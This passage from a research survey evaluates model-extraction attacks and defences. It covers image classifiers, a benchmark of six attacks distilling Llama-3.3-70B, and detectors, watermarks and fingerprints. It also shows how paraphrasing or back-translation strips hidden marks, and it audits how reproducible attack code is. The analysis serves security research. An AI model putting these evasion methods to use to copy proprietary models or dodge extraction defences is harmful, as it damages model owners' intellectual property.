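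The target can affect an attack's result more than anything the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues kept the attack and the target's architecture the same and changed the dataset. Fidelity was 92.7% for a target trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and 52.4% for one trained on STL10, which contains more complex photographs. If one team had tested its attack on Fashion-MNIST and another on STL10, both attacks would have fallen under the same one of the 24 cases, even though the datasets alone could produce a 40-point difference in fidelity.

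Pre-training creates a similar problem. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues report a data-free, label-only attack that reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries. An earlier attack with the same restrictions reached 78.7% with 20 million. The newer attack used 2,000 times fewer queries, but it got its images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and its substitute had already been trained on ImageNet. An attack that has to train its own generator doesn't have these resources, so some of the improvement may come from resources that the 24 cases don't record.

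*Machine learning privacy* (2021) offers another reason to distrust rankings assembled from separate papers. It introduced MET, a tool for running several published attacks on any model and dataset. When attackers could see only inputs and outputs, the attacks performed similarly. If that result holds more widely, much of the difference between published scores comes from the test conditions.

Comparing scores across cases is useful when the attack stays the same and only one assumption changes, because the difference shows how much that assumption helped the attack. The gains from probabilities listed above come from such comparisons, and comparing attacks only within a case would miss them. These gains also show why testing one attack is not enough. A service owner would conclude from Gong and colleagues' results that hiding probabilities barely matters, but from Atli and colleagues' results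 that it matters a lot.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, apply this approach systematically to graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things such as products that people buy together. They ran 12 attacks on ten graphs, with the same budgets and shared sets of queries. The attacker had the features of each item, the connections between items, both, or neither. Strong attacks that normally use real data performed almost as well with only features or only connections, but collapsed without either. Measuring the value of features and connections separately and adding the two would therefore be misleading, because an attacker who has one gains little from the other. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) also varies the attacker's budget, data and knowledge of the architecture, for larger graph models.

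GraphIP-Bench also shows how unstable the scores can be. On a graph of computer products, one attack had an average fidelity of 67.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points. Three scores between 0% and 100% can only have that average and spread if one was below 20% and the other two were close to 90% or higher. A researcher who ran the attack only once could therefore have concluded either that it worked well or that it failed.

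Attacks that use different amounts of knowledge can also be compared, but the result is clear only if the attack using less knowledge scores higher on the same target with the same budget. It is then the better attack for that purpose, because an attacker who knows more could always ignore the extra knowledge and use the same attack, for example by discarding the probabilities and keeping the labels. If the attack using more knowledge scores higher, either the method or the extra knowledge could be responsible.

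### What each assumption was worth on CIFAR-10

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 substitutes against each of three targets that returned only labels, one for each combination of three substitute architectures, three data sources, five query budgets, and four ways of choosing queries. The targets were SimpleNet, a small network with 91.8% accuracy, and two versions of the larger ResNet-34. One version was trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch and reached 93.6%, and the other was pre-trained on ImageNet and reached 97.1%.

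The attacker's data mattered a great deal, as earlier researchers had assumed. For randomly chosen queries, the table gives the fidelity of a pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. CINIC-10 contains photographs from the same ten classes.

| Attacker's data | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
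| Problem-domain (CINIC-10) | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Generated images | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.3% |

An attacker with CINIC-10 can make up for much of her disadvantage by sending more queries. She needs about 5,000 to match an attacker who sends 1,000 with the original data, and at equal budgets the gap between them shrinks from 11 points at the smallest budget to under 4 at the largest. An attacker with generated images stays about 16 points behind at both budgets, and she does worse with 45,000 queries than the attacker with original data does with 1,000. Any claim about how much a type of data helps an attacker therefore needs to state the query budget.

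Knowing the target's architecture helped less than expected. After 1,000 queries to the same ResNet-34 target, a ResNet-34 substitute had a fidelity of 78.7%, nearly 4 points below a ResNet-18 substitute. After 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 substitute was ahead by 0.1 points. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose an architecture to suit the amount and complexity of their data instead of matching the target's complexity.

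Part of the evidence is less clear, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training. SimpleNet did badly as a substitute even when the target was also SimpleNet. After 1,000 queries its fidelity was 50.4%, compared with 81.3% for ResNet-18. But both ResNet substitutes were pre-trained on ImageNet and SimpleNet was not. By 45,000 queries the gap had shrunk from 31 points to 1, as one would expect if most of it came from pre-training. Testing a ResNet-18 substitute without pre-training would have separated the two effects.

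The target's own accuracy affected fidelity more than researchers had realised. With 45,000 original images and matching architectures, fidelity rose with the target's accuracy, from 90.6% to 93.5% to 96.8%. Substitutes reproduced 95–98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21–51% of their wrong ones, so a target that makes few mistakes is easier to copy. An attack tested on a target with 97% accuracy therefore has an advantage of several percentage points in fidelity over one tested on a target with 92% accuracy.

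Oliynyk and colleagues describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but a substitute can exceed it by also matching the target's wrong answers. In their results, a ResNet-34 substitute agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test images, although SimpleNet was right on 91.76%. The tendency for fidelity to rise with the target's accuracy also depends on having good data. When a ResNet-18 substitute was trained on 45,000 generated images, its fidelity was lowest for the most accurate target (74.0%) and highest for the least accurate (78.8%).

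Substitutes also seem to copy a target better when the two have similar training histories. A SimpleNet substitute trained on 45,000 generated images had a fidelity of 68.3% to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but only 51.0% to the pre-trained version. With original images, the gap was about 1 point. Pre-trained substitutes copied the pre-trained target very well when they had good data, so the larger gap isn't evidence that pre-training protects a model.

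Selecting queries by active learning usually affected fidelity less than the choice of data did. With generated images and 10,000 queries, active learning raised fidelity by 3 to 5 points across the three targets. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes lowered fidelity, probably because the first substitute was too weak to select useful inputs. Small differences are hard to interpret because the tables give only one score per combination and don't show the spread across repeated runs. In one series, fidelity fell from 72.1% to 69.2% as the budget rose from 5,000 to 20,000 queries, then rose to 74.0% at 45,000, and fluctuations of that size could hide or create a gain of 2 points.

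The same experiments show why attacks need a shared test set. One substitute model had a fidelity of 92.9% on generated images like those it was trained on, but 77.3% on CIFAR-10. Another had a fidelity of 77.9% on CINIC-10, but 89.6% on CIFAR-10. If the first attacker had tested on generated images and the second on CINIC-10, the worse attack would have ranked first.

### Six attacks on one language model

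Attacks on language models are harder to compare because they differ in how they write questions and how they use the answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks under shared conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model served through an interface that returned only text. Every substitute started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, and every attack had 1,000 queries.

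Four attacks used the same questions and the same recorded answers, so random variation in the target's responses couldn't favour any of them. About 80% of the question pool came from real chatbot conversations and the rest from public question sets. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into its own templates, and QEDKS used templates and follow-ups to expand three starting questions into 1,000. Liu and colleagues kept these differences because writing the questions is part of those attacks.

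They measured accuracy as the average over six tasks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. For fidelity, they used BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of words in two responses. On their scale, identical texts score 1, and texts that are little more similar than unrelated ones score near 0. Repetition is the share of a response's four-word sequences that are repeats.

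| Attack | What the substitute learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer text extracted from each response | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Full answers to questions the attack generates | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| SODA | Pairs that rank the target's answer above the substitute's | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
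| LoRD | Comparisons between the target's answers and the substitute's attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | A second model that learns to tell the two models' answers apart | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

No attack is best on every measure. Model Leeching ties for the highest accuracy but has the lowest fidelity, presumably because its substitute is trained on short answers that don't show how the target explains them. LoRD and GAD use the most elaborate training and have the lowest accuracy. GAD does best on the mathematics task, but more than half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

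The top three attacks differ by at most 0.07 points, which is too little to matter. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference between two attacks has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the limited number of test questions alone. Variation between training runs could be larger, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their tables also give two accuracies for SeqKD with the same models and budget, 61.1% in the main comparison and 58.3% as the baseline for a later test. They don't explain this gap, which is larger than SeqKD's lead over QEDKS.

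A more serious problem is that the benchmark has no score for the substitute before the attack. The runs with 100 queries give a rough estimate of that score. SeqKD adjusts the weights once per 32 examples, so 100 queries allow about three small adjustments, after which the substitute's accuracy was already 60.7%. Using 1,000 queries raised it by only 0.4 points. For the other three attacks tested at both budgets, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +0.3 points. The substitute, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could probably do most of these tasks before the attack. If so, the accuracy column mainly shows how much each attack disturbed the model's existing abilities.

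With 10,000 queries, the largest budget, SeqKD's fidelity fell to 0.139 and its repetition rose to 0.464, while Model Leeching's accuracy fell to 56.3%. More answers shouldn't hurt a competent attacker, who can always train on 1,000 of them and discard the rest. Liu and colleagues didn't tune the substitutes' adapters (the small sets of added weights they trained) for each budget, and they always kept the final version of each substitute. The decline therefore reflects training settings poorly suited to 10,000 examples, and a tuned attack might have improved instead.

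Even the shared conditions left some training settings unmatched. SeqKD and QEDKS both train directly on full answers, but QEDKS went through its data twice and used a learning rate ten times higher, so a difference between their results could come from the questions or from the settings. The ranking also changed with the models. In the defence tests, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the substitute started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training in following instructions. QEDKS reached 63.3% and SeqKD 57.6%, turning a 2-point deficit into a lead of almost 6 points. QEDKS began with only three questions, so if its lead held under equal training settings, it could be an example of an attack doing better with less data.

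### Ten defences and two adaptive attacks

Defences have different goals, so Liu and colleagues sensibly refuse to combine them into one score. They tested most defences against three of the attacks: SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA.

| Goal of the defence | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect suspicious queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT caught all QEDKS traffic and almost no SeqKD traffic |
| Make the answers less useful for training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | Accuracy changed by −3.5 to +0.6 points |
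| Put a hidden mark in the answers that the substitute inherits | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | No mark showed up reliably |
| Recognise a finished copy | DuFFin | Worse than guessing |

The detectors examined queries in batches of 50. QEDKS's generated follow-ups form an unusual pattern, whereas SeqKD's questions look like ordinary use because most of them are ordinary questions. An owner who tested only against QEDKS would think MMD and SEAT were perfect. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because Liu and colleagues measured them on only four held-out batches of ordinary traffic. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of those four.

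Among the methods that alter answers, ADS had the clearest effect, lowering QEDKS's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%. It lowered SeqKD's accuracy by less than 1 point and slightly raised SODA's. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to how the attacks use answers. Alternatively, SeqKD and SODA may have learned so little from the target that ADS had almost nothing to disrupt. A score for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B would help to decide between these explanations, because it would show whether the two attacks worked well enough to test the defence.

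The results for hidden marks include false positives as well as missing signals. The Radioactivity detector returned a p-value of about 0.00000003, overwhelming evidence of a mark, for a QEDKS substitute that had trained on unmarked answers. For SODA, the evidence was stronger without the mark ($p=0.03$) than with it ($p=0.18$). GINSEW's signal-to-noise scores were effectively zero with and without the mark (around $10^{-20}$ or lower), so the differences between them mean little.

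DuFFin compares a suspect's answers to 508 test questions with the target's. It should rank copies above models that aren't copies, but it did so in only 2 of the 12 possible pairings. The highest score, 0.705, went to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues used as an unrelated control. Its strong agreement with the target is not surprising, because the two models belong to the same family, and a better set of controls might have made DuFFin look better. But the SeqKD and SODA substitutes also scored below all the other controls, which suggests that they had picked up little of the target's behaviour on these questions.

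An adaptive attacker knows there may be a defence and changes her method to get past it. Liu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on SeqKD. Both rewrite the target's answers before training to try to remove a hidden mark. One paraphrases the answers with a program called DIPPER, and the other translates them into French and back. Neither can succeed unless the substitute would otherwise inherit the mark, and Liu and colleagues point out that ADFP and GINSEW left no such mark. With Radioactivity, the p-value was 0.31 before rewriting and 0.53 or 0.80 afterwards, so the evidence was too weak to accuse anyone even before the answers were rewritten.

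Across the three kinds of marked answers, rewriting by back-translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and paraphrasing lowered it by 0 to 4. Both methods cut fidelity by more than half. An attacker who only wants a capable model might accept the loss from paraphrasing, but both methods work poorly for one who wants a faithful copy.

### What text-only access leaves out

All six attackers saw only the target's text, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much risk an owner adds by also returning the probability of each word. On CIFAR-10, access to probabilities added anywhere from 2 to 35 points, and there is no good reason to assume that the effect for language models lies at either end of that range. The tests also leave out services that let customers fine-tune the target, and summaries of hidden reasoning. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, such summaries nearly doubled the success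 rate of one student model.

Liu and colleagues also took the target's most probable next word every time, which removes the usual variation in a chatbot's answers. An attacker who wanted to copy that variation would have to use some of her queries to repeat questions.

Under the 24-case framework, each change to the interface would count as a new case, and running the same attacks in the old and new cases would measure the effect of the change. SeqKD would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could keep the same questions, models and budget, but let the substitute learn from the target's word probabilities instead of only the chosen words. They would not need anyone's permission, because the target's weights are public.

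## What happens to a comparison when attack code is missing?

To compare attacks, a researcher needs a public target and a working version of every attack, but many attack papers come without code. Nayan and colleagues, whose success rates for file attacks on Android apps appeared earlier, also checked which published attacks on phones and other devices they could obtain and run. They then tried some of these attacks on models from real apps.

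### An audit of 25 attacks

Nayan and colleagues first looked in each paper for a link to its code, then searched for the title on Papers With Code, an index of papers and their software. They wrote to the authors only if the paper was new. If they still had no code, they recorded the attack as having none. When they had code, two graduate students in cybersecurity had at most a week to reproduce the paper's results with it. A project also failed the audit if it depended on systems or hardware that were no longer available or maintained.

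Counting the entries in their list gives the following totals.

| Route | Attacks | With code | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| File attacks (two also read memory) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Query attacks | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 25 | 10 | 8 |

A benchmark limited to attacks with working code would include three of the four file attacks but only two of the 14 side-channel attacks. If most of the successful attacks on phone models in that benchmark went through the app's files, that would partly reflect which researchers had shared their code.

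Code for defences is easier to get. In a parallel list of 25 defences, 18 had code and 16 were reproducible. Companies or other industry groups maintain six of the 18, but without those, 12 of the remaining 19 defences still had code (63%, compared with 40% of attacks). The imbalance probably makes defences look stronger than they are, because researchers can only test them against attacks they can run, and a defence that stops those may still fail against the others. For example, Nayan and colleagues tested two defences against query attacks, and both times they used Knockoff Nets, one of the few query attacks with working public code.

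At least one of the "no code" entries is wrong. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) shows how to infer a network's architecture and training settings from its answers. Oh and colleagues linked to the code at the end of the abstract and named the repository on a poster about the work. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository was created in December 2017 and last changed in June 2019, years before the audit. The corrected count is therefore 11 of 25, though nobody in the audit tried to run this eleventh attack. The count is best read as a minimum, because an audit is more likely to miss code that exists than to record code that doesn't.

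The "reproduced" column includes DeepSteal, a side-channel attack that infers weights from memory faults, but it arguably should have failed under Nayan and colleagues' own rule on unavailable hardware. They couldn't run DeepSteal on their collected models because it supported only four outdated hardware architectures, and they left it out of their power measurements because they lacked the hardware. They may have reproduced some part of the original results that didn't need the hardware, but they don't explain this.

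Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) complain in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* that papers on reproducibility often leave the meaning of the word unclear. The ambiguity matters a great deal for a benchmark, which needs an attack to work on targets that the attack's designers never saw. Code that repeats a published result on the original target may be useless on any other.

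### From the authors' models to real apps

Nayan and colleagues examined this in field tests, using their collection of about 16,500 models, roughly 3,000 of them distinct, from Android apps dating from 2020 onwards. They chose tools to represent each route, preferring popular ones that used the same method as most other attacks on that route.

| Tool | Route | Real models tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
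| ModelXray | File | About 3,000 distinct models | Extracted 33.83% |
| ModelXtractor | Memory | 10 of the 27 encrypted models in formats it supports | No complete, usable model |
| DeepSniffer | Side channel | Saved models in two formats, number not given | Could not infer the layers because the log files were incompatible |
| DeepSteal | Side channel | None | Could not run the collected models |
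| ML-Doctor | Query | 8 distinct PyTorch models | Could not load any of them |

DeepSniffer and ML-Doctor did work on the models from their own papers. ML-Doctor was 92–94% accurate when Nayan and colleagues repeated its original set-up. *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises the finding in two claims: the selected tools work on sample models from the tools' creators, and they may not work on real ones. Outsiders can check the first claim by downloading the team's repository. To check the second on the same models, they have to request the model files, which are large and may be other companies' intellectual property.

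Only ModelXray produced a success rate on real models. The rate was 48.81% of all copies but 33.83% of distinct models, or about 8,050 copies and 1,015 distinct models based on the rounded totals. Unprotected models therefore appeared about eight times each on average, and the others about four times.

One plausible reason is that many apps include the same free public model, which nobody has reason to protect. If so, neither rate measures how often owners leave a valuable model unprotected. To measure that, a researcher would have to exclude free public models from the sample before calculating the rate.

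Both denominators also depend on how Nayan and colleagues counted models. They identified duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that match when two files are identical. If two developers encrypt the same model with different keys, the hashes differ and the files count as two distinct protected models, which lowers the 33.83%. Nayan and colleagues also used ModelXray both to find models and to extract them, so models disguised too well for it to detect are missing from both denominators, which raises both rates. The published figures don't show which error affects the 33.83% more.

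The table also doesn't show that file attacks are stronger than memory attacks. ModelXray was run on every model in the collection, including all the unprotected ones, while ModelXtractor was run only on encrypted models, which a plain file attack can't read. ModelXray could extract a third of the models only because their owners hadn't protected them.

### Failed, would not run, or never tried

A zero in a table of results can mean that the attack ran and failed, that the code wouldn't run on the target, or that nobody tried it. Only the first is evidence that the target resists the attack.

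ML-Doctor's result belongs to the second group. The tool couldn't load the eight PyTorch models, so it never sent them any queries. Someone who wrote a converter for the files might find that all eight are easy to copy, or that none are. The other 3,000 or so distinct models belong to the third group, because ML-Doctor requires PyTorch files in a particular format. Reporting the result as "0 of 8" would make a file-format problem look like successful protection, and "0 of 3,000" would be even more misleading.

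ModelXtractor failed in all ten attempts, for several reasons. Some apps blocked the instrumentation it relies on, which is a real obstacle for an attacker. Others never ran the model during the test, or first required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. An attacker who has such an account would get past that step easily. Even when a model was in memory, ModelXtractor had trouble finding where it began and ended, because the tool searches for text markers that depend on the software version. Nayan and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed for each reason, so readers can't tell how much of the result is due to protected apps, missing accounts or a fragile tool. Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since one member of the team co-wrote the paper that introduced ModelXtractor.

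Missing code contributed to this result too. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed a method for working out from an app's code which taps and screens will make the app run the model. Nayan and colleagues thought this would complement ModelXtractor well, but they found no public code for the method.

Deng and colleagues also show how much a tool's compatibility can change a result. They collected 245 models from 62,583 apps and tested existing methods for altering inputs so that a model gives the wrong answer. These methods worked directly on only 6.53% of the models. The researchers' own approach raised the success rate to 47.35%. The first figure therefore reflected the limits of the tools more than the models' resistance to attack. Fooling a model is different from extracting it, but tests of extraction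 can have the same problem.

A crash does count as a failure if an app developer just wants to know whether someone with a spare afternoon could steal the model using free software. For that question, it matters little whether the software failed because of encryption or a missing log file. Nayan and colleagues mostly want to know whether research tools work in practice, so their broad conclusion that many don't still stands. That doesn't mean the models are safe from an attacker willing to repair the tools, and a competitor who wants a particular model could well spend more than a week on it.

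### How much can the missing attacks change a result?

Suppose that someone runs the eight reproduced attacks against a new target and six succeed (an invented figure). The obvious summary is a success rate of 75%. But the list has 25 attacks, and the other 17 might all fail or all succeed. If $s$ of the $t$ tested attacks succeed, out of $N$ in total, the success rate for the whole list lies between

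$$\frac{s}{N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s+(N-t)}{N}$$

With $s=6$, $t=8$ and $N=25$, that is between 6/25 and 23/25, or 24% and 92%. The gap is $(N-t)/N$, here 68 percentage points, whatever the test results. Getting one more attack to run would narrow it by four points, but repeating the eight attacks more carefully wouldn't change it.

Comparing two targets is harder still. If six of the eight attacks work on target A and three work on target B, A looks clearly more exposed. But over the whole list, A's success rate could be anywhere from 80 points above B's, if all 17 missing attacks work only on A, to 56 points below it, if they work only on B. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how much a ranking over all 25 attacks would depend on assumptions about the missing ones.

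People usually assume that the missing attacks would do about as well as the available ones, which gives 75% again. This would be reasonable if code went missing at random, but 12 of the 17 missing attacks use side channels. Their success depends mainly on how much access the attacker has to the hardware, and the results of file and query attacks don't measure that access.

A clear threat model can narrow the bounds more honestly. If an attacker can only send queries, the file and side-channel attacks don't belong in the denominator. That leaves seven attacks, and three of them ran. If two of those three succeed, the rate is between 29% and 86%. This range is still wide, but it is more useful than a percentage that mixes attacks made through a website with attacks that require a probe on the chip.

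Missing code matters less when an attack succeeds, because one working attack is enough to prove that a model is vulnerable. A claim of safety requires much more evidence, because even if all eight attacks failed, up to 68% of the attacks on the list could still succeed.

### Is the field unusually bad at sharing code?

Attacks on device models seem to be typical of machine-learning security in how often their code is available. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found code for 298, or 40%, the same share as in the original count of 25 attacks. Their sample was much broader than attacks, since it included any security paper that trained a model.

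Of the 298 sets of code, 56% did not run, and only 20% reproduced the published result to within 5%. Those 20% represent about 8% of the original 744 papers. Most of the obstacles were mundane, such as outdated software packages and missing files. One project's main program was entirely commented out. Another project's paper reported faster performance, but its code printed only "DONE!".

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, extended the work to 2,009 papers on all areas of security at four other conferences. They found code or data for 579 papers, and 35% of those ran. They separated code that didn't run (51%) from code that needed hardware or a licence they didn't have (11%) and code that was still running after ten hours (3%). Nayan and colleagues' rules group code that didn't run with code that needed unavailable hardware or licences,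 although a lab with the right equipment might have no trouble running the latter.

Some conferences ask independent evaluators to test the code and award badges to papers that pass. The highest badge means that the evaluators reproduced the main claims. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 projects with this badge and succeeded with 43. About 12% of the projects were impossible to find or lacked essential parts. Among the complete ones, 27% needed resources that are hard to obtain and 22% did not run within an hour.

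| Audit | Projects with code | Time allowed for set-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues | 10 attacks | Up to a week | 80% reproduced |
| Olszewski and colleagues (2023) | 298 | One hour | 44% ran, 20% gave the same result |
| Olszewski and colleagues (2025) | 579 | One hour | 35% ran |
| Mirkovic and colleagues | 97 with the top badge | One hour | 44% reused |

The time limit is probably one reason why Nayan and colleagues did so much better, though ten well-known attacks are a small and favourable sample. Any benchmark that excludes attacks because "the code doesn't work" should report how long its team spent on each one. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the attack was broken or the team gave up too early.

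Older attacks are also less likely to have working code. In the 2025 audit, the share of papers with code rose from about 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and Nayan and colleagues had the most trouble with projects more than five years old. A benchmark that includes only working code will therefore contain mostly recent attacks. This matters little if newer attacks have replaced the older ones, but testing whether they have is one purpose of a benchmark.

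### Rewriting a missing attack

When there is no code, a researcher can often rebuild the attack from the paper. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 255 machine-learning papers in which a researcher worked only from the written descriptions and replicated 62% of the papers. But rebuilding an attack can involve a lot of guesswork, because many papers don't fully describe their models' settings. Of the 744 papers in Olszewski and colleagues' own audit, 312 described the settings fully, 165 described some of them, and 267 described none.

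Researchers may also favour their own attack in the comparison. They usually reimplement older attacks to show that their new one is better, so they have good reason to tune the new one carefully. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and each one's score varies with its settings, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If a researcher tries 20 settings for her own attack and keeps the best, but runs the older attack once with guessed settings, her attack will lead by almost four points on average, because the expected maximum of 20 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. This can happen without any cheating, and she may not notice that she treated the attacks differently.

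Researchers in other fields have found evidence of weak baselines. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) mention a reproduction of 12 recommender systems (programs that suggest products or films) in which conceptually simpler methods outperformed 11 of the 12. The original researchers probably compared their systems with poorly tuned versions of the simpler methods, although unlucky choices of data could also have contributed to the result.

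Using the original code removes much of the guesswork, but the comparison can still be unfair. The code's default settings suit the target it was developed on and can be badly wrong elsewhere. For example, SeqKD's fidelity fell with 10,000 queries under settings that nobody had adjusted for the larger budget. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) also point out that if a bug produced the original result, rerunning the same code will reproduce the bug. An independent reimplementation might expose it.

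The best check on a rebuilt attack is to run it on the original target first. If it reaches the published score there, a poor score on a new target probably means the new target resists the attack. If it doesn't, either the rebuilt version is weak or the published score was too high, and the benchmark's results don't show which. The attack then belongs with those that nobody could test, however low its score on the new target.

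Help from the original authors should make a reimplementation stronger. The closest evidence comes from two conferences in the 2025 audit. At ACSAC, evaluators and authors exchange comments for a month and fix problems as they arise. Code that went through this process was 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than other code from the conference (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, where authors submit the code and evaluators then test it, the interval ran from −18 to +27 points, so there was no clear benefit. Authors choose whether to take part, and those with tidy code may be more likely to do so, so the exchange may explain only part of the difference at ACSAC.

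Contacting authors can also bias the comparison. If only half of them reply, their attacks will be better tuned than the rest. Nayan and colleagues' rule of contacting authors only about new papers would have the same effect, because older attacks would not get their authors' help. A benchmark could at least send every author the same questions and publish which attacks had their authors' help.

### Should researchers publish attack code?

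Researchers sometimes withhold attack code deliberately. They may fear that a working tool would let people with little skill steal models already on millions of phones, and that developers would be slow to update their apps. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) accept that there are legitimate reasons to withhold material, including private data and commercial interests, and call for a discussion of how to judge papers that do so. It is hard to know how often caution is the reason. Of the 269 papers in their audit that kept their data private, 243 gave no explanation.

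The case for withholding attack code depends on the type of attack. It is weak for file attacks, which use widely available tools to unpack apps and copy whatever is unprotected. Side-channel code is of limited use without a probe or a program on the same machine as the target. Secrecy could matter most for memory attacks, which currently require a lot of manual work and knowledge of how software stores models. A polished tool would remove much of the need for both. ModelXtractor's code is public, but it is evidently not such a tool.

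Withholding attack code also hurts defenders. Without it, app developers can't test their own protection against the attack, and other researchers can't check whether the attack works only on the models in the original paper. The technique may also have protective uses. Oh and colleagues suggest that knowing more about a hidden image-recognition model could help people alter their private photographs so that it fails to recognise them. On balance, publishing the code seems right for most of the 25 attacks, though memory attacks are the most likely exception.

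Sharing code only on request tends to fail. Olszewski and colleagues waited months for some replies in their first audit, and in the second, one contact address no longer existed. Giving the material to a trusted evaluator is more durable. For two papers at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, the evaluation committee saw sensitive user data that was not shown to the public. A benchmark's operators could hold attack code on the same terms and publish only the scores. They would need to run it on isolated machines, because one project in the 2025 audit switched off a standard memory protection on the tester's computer and left it off, without mentioning this in the instructions.

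For side-channel attacks, researchers can also publish the recorded measurements with the code that analyses them. One project in the 2023 audit didn't include its data or provide a way to collect them without a $1,000 oscilloscope. With the recordings, anyone could have checked the analysis and tried a better one on the same signals. Recordings from one device don't show whether the attack works on another, so testing a new target would still require the oscilloscope.

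## Why are most test targets open systems, and how does that distort the results?

Most researchers test their attacks on an open-weight model or on a model they trained themselves on public data, even when they designed the attack for closed services. They know everything about both kinds of target, so both are open for testing purposes.

### The case for open targets

Most test targets are open systems mainly because testers need ground truth to check an attack's results. If an attacker estimates that a closed model has 40 layers, nobody outside the company can tell whether she is right. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a tester may also be unable to measure a substitute model's accuracy on the target's original task, or the number of queries per weight, because she doesn't know the task's data or the number of weights.

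Open targets are also convenient because they come in file formats that research tools can read, whereas ML-Doctor couldn't load the models from real apps. And a downloaded model stays the same, while the owner of a closed service can replace the model during the experiment.

Testing a model through a paid API can cost far more than running an open model on one's own machines. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used up to about 800 billion tokens per model (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost up to about $800,000 per model. They ran the models on their own machines, so they paid only for computing time.

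Researchers also have a legal reason to test open systems. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the law protects models as trade secrets, and a secret that leaks loses its protection. Copying a closed model, even for research, could therefore destroy its owner's intellectual property.

The best argument for open targets is that publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers. If a query attack succeeds on an open-weight model behind a restricted interface, it should also succeed on a closed model with the same architecture, training and interface. Open targets also let researchers change one thing at a time, which is how they measured the value of original data or a known architecture. When an attack on a closed service fails, researchers learn little because they can't find out why. Many closed products probably contain public models, judging by how many identical copies Nayan and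 colleagues found in apps.

This is a good argument for testing on open targets first, but a hosting company may not be running the published model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a test of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Researchers who rent an open-weight model instead of running it themselves should check that it matches the published one.

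### The same few targets in 47 papers

The argument also assumes that open targets resemble closed ones in the ways that matter to an attack. That is hard to judge when researchers keep using the same few targets. The table shows the most common targets in the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed. A paper with several targets counts in several rows.

| Target's training data | Papers | Target's architecture | Papers |
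|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 38 | ResNet-34 | 20 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 21 | AlexNet | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18 | LeNet | 9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15 | ResNet-18 | 9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 13 | VGG16 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 8 | ResNet-50 | 6 |

All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Each dataset consists of tiny images in ten classes, and attacks generally do better on MNIST than on harder data. One attack that sends random noise as its queries works on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 classifiers. None of the papers tested attacks on an EfficientNet or a vision transformer, two newer kinds of network that do very well on CIFAR-10, so these papers don't show whether the attacks would work on them.

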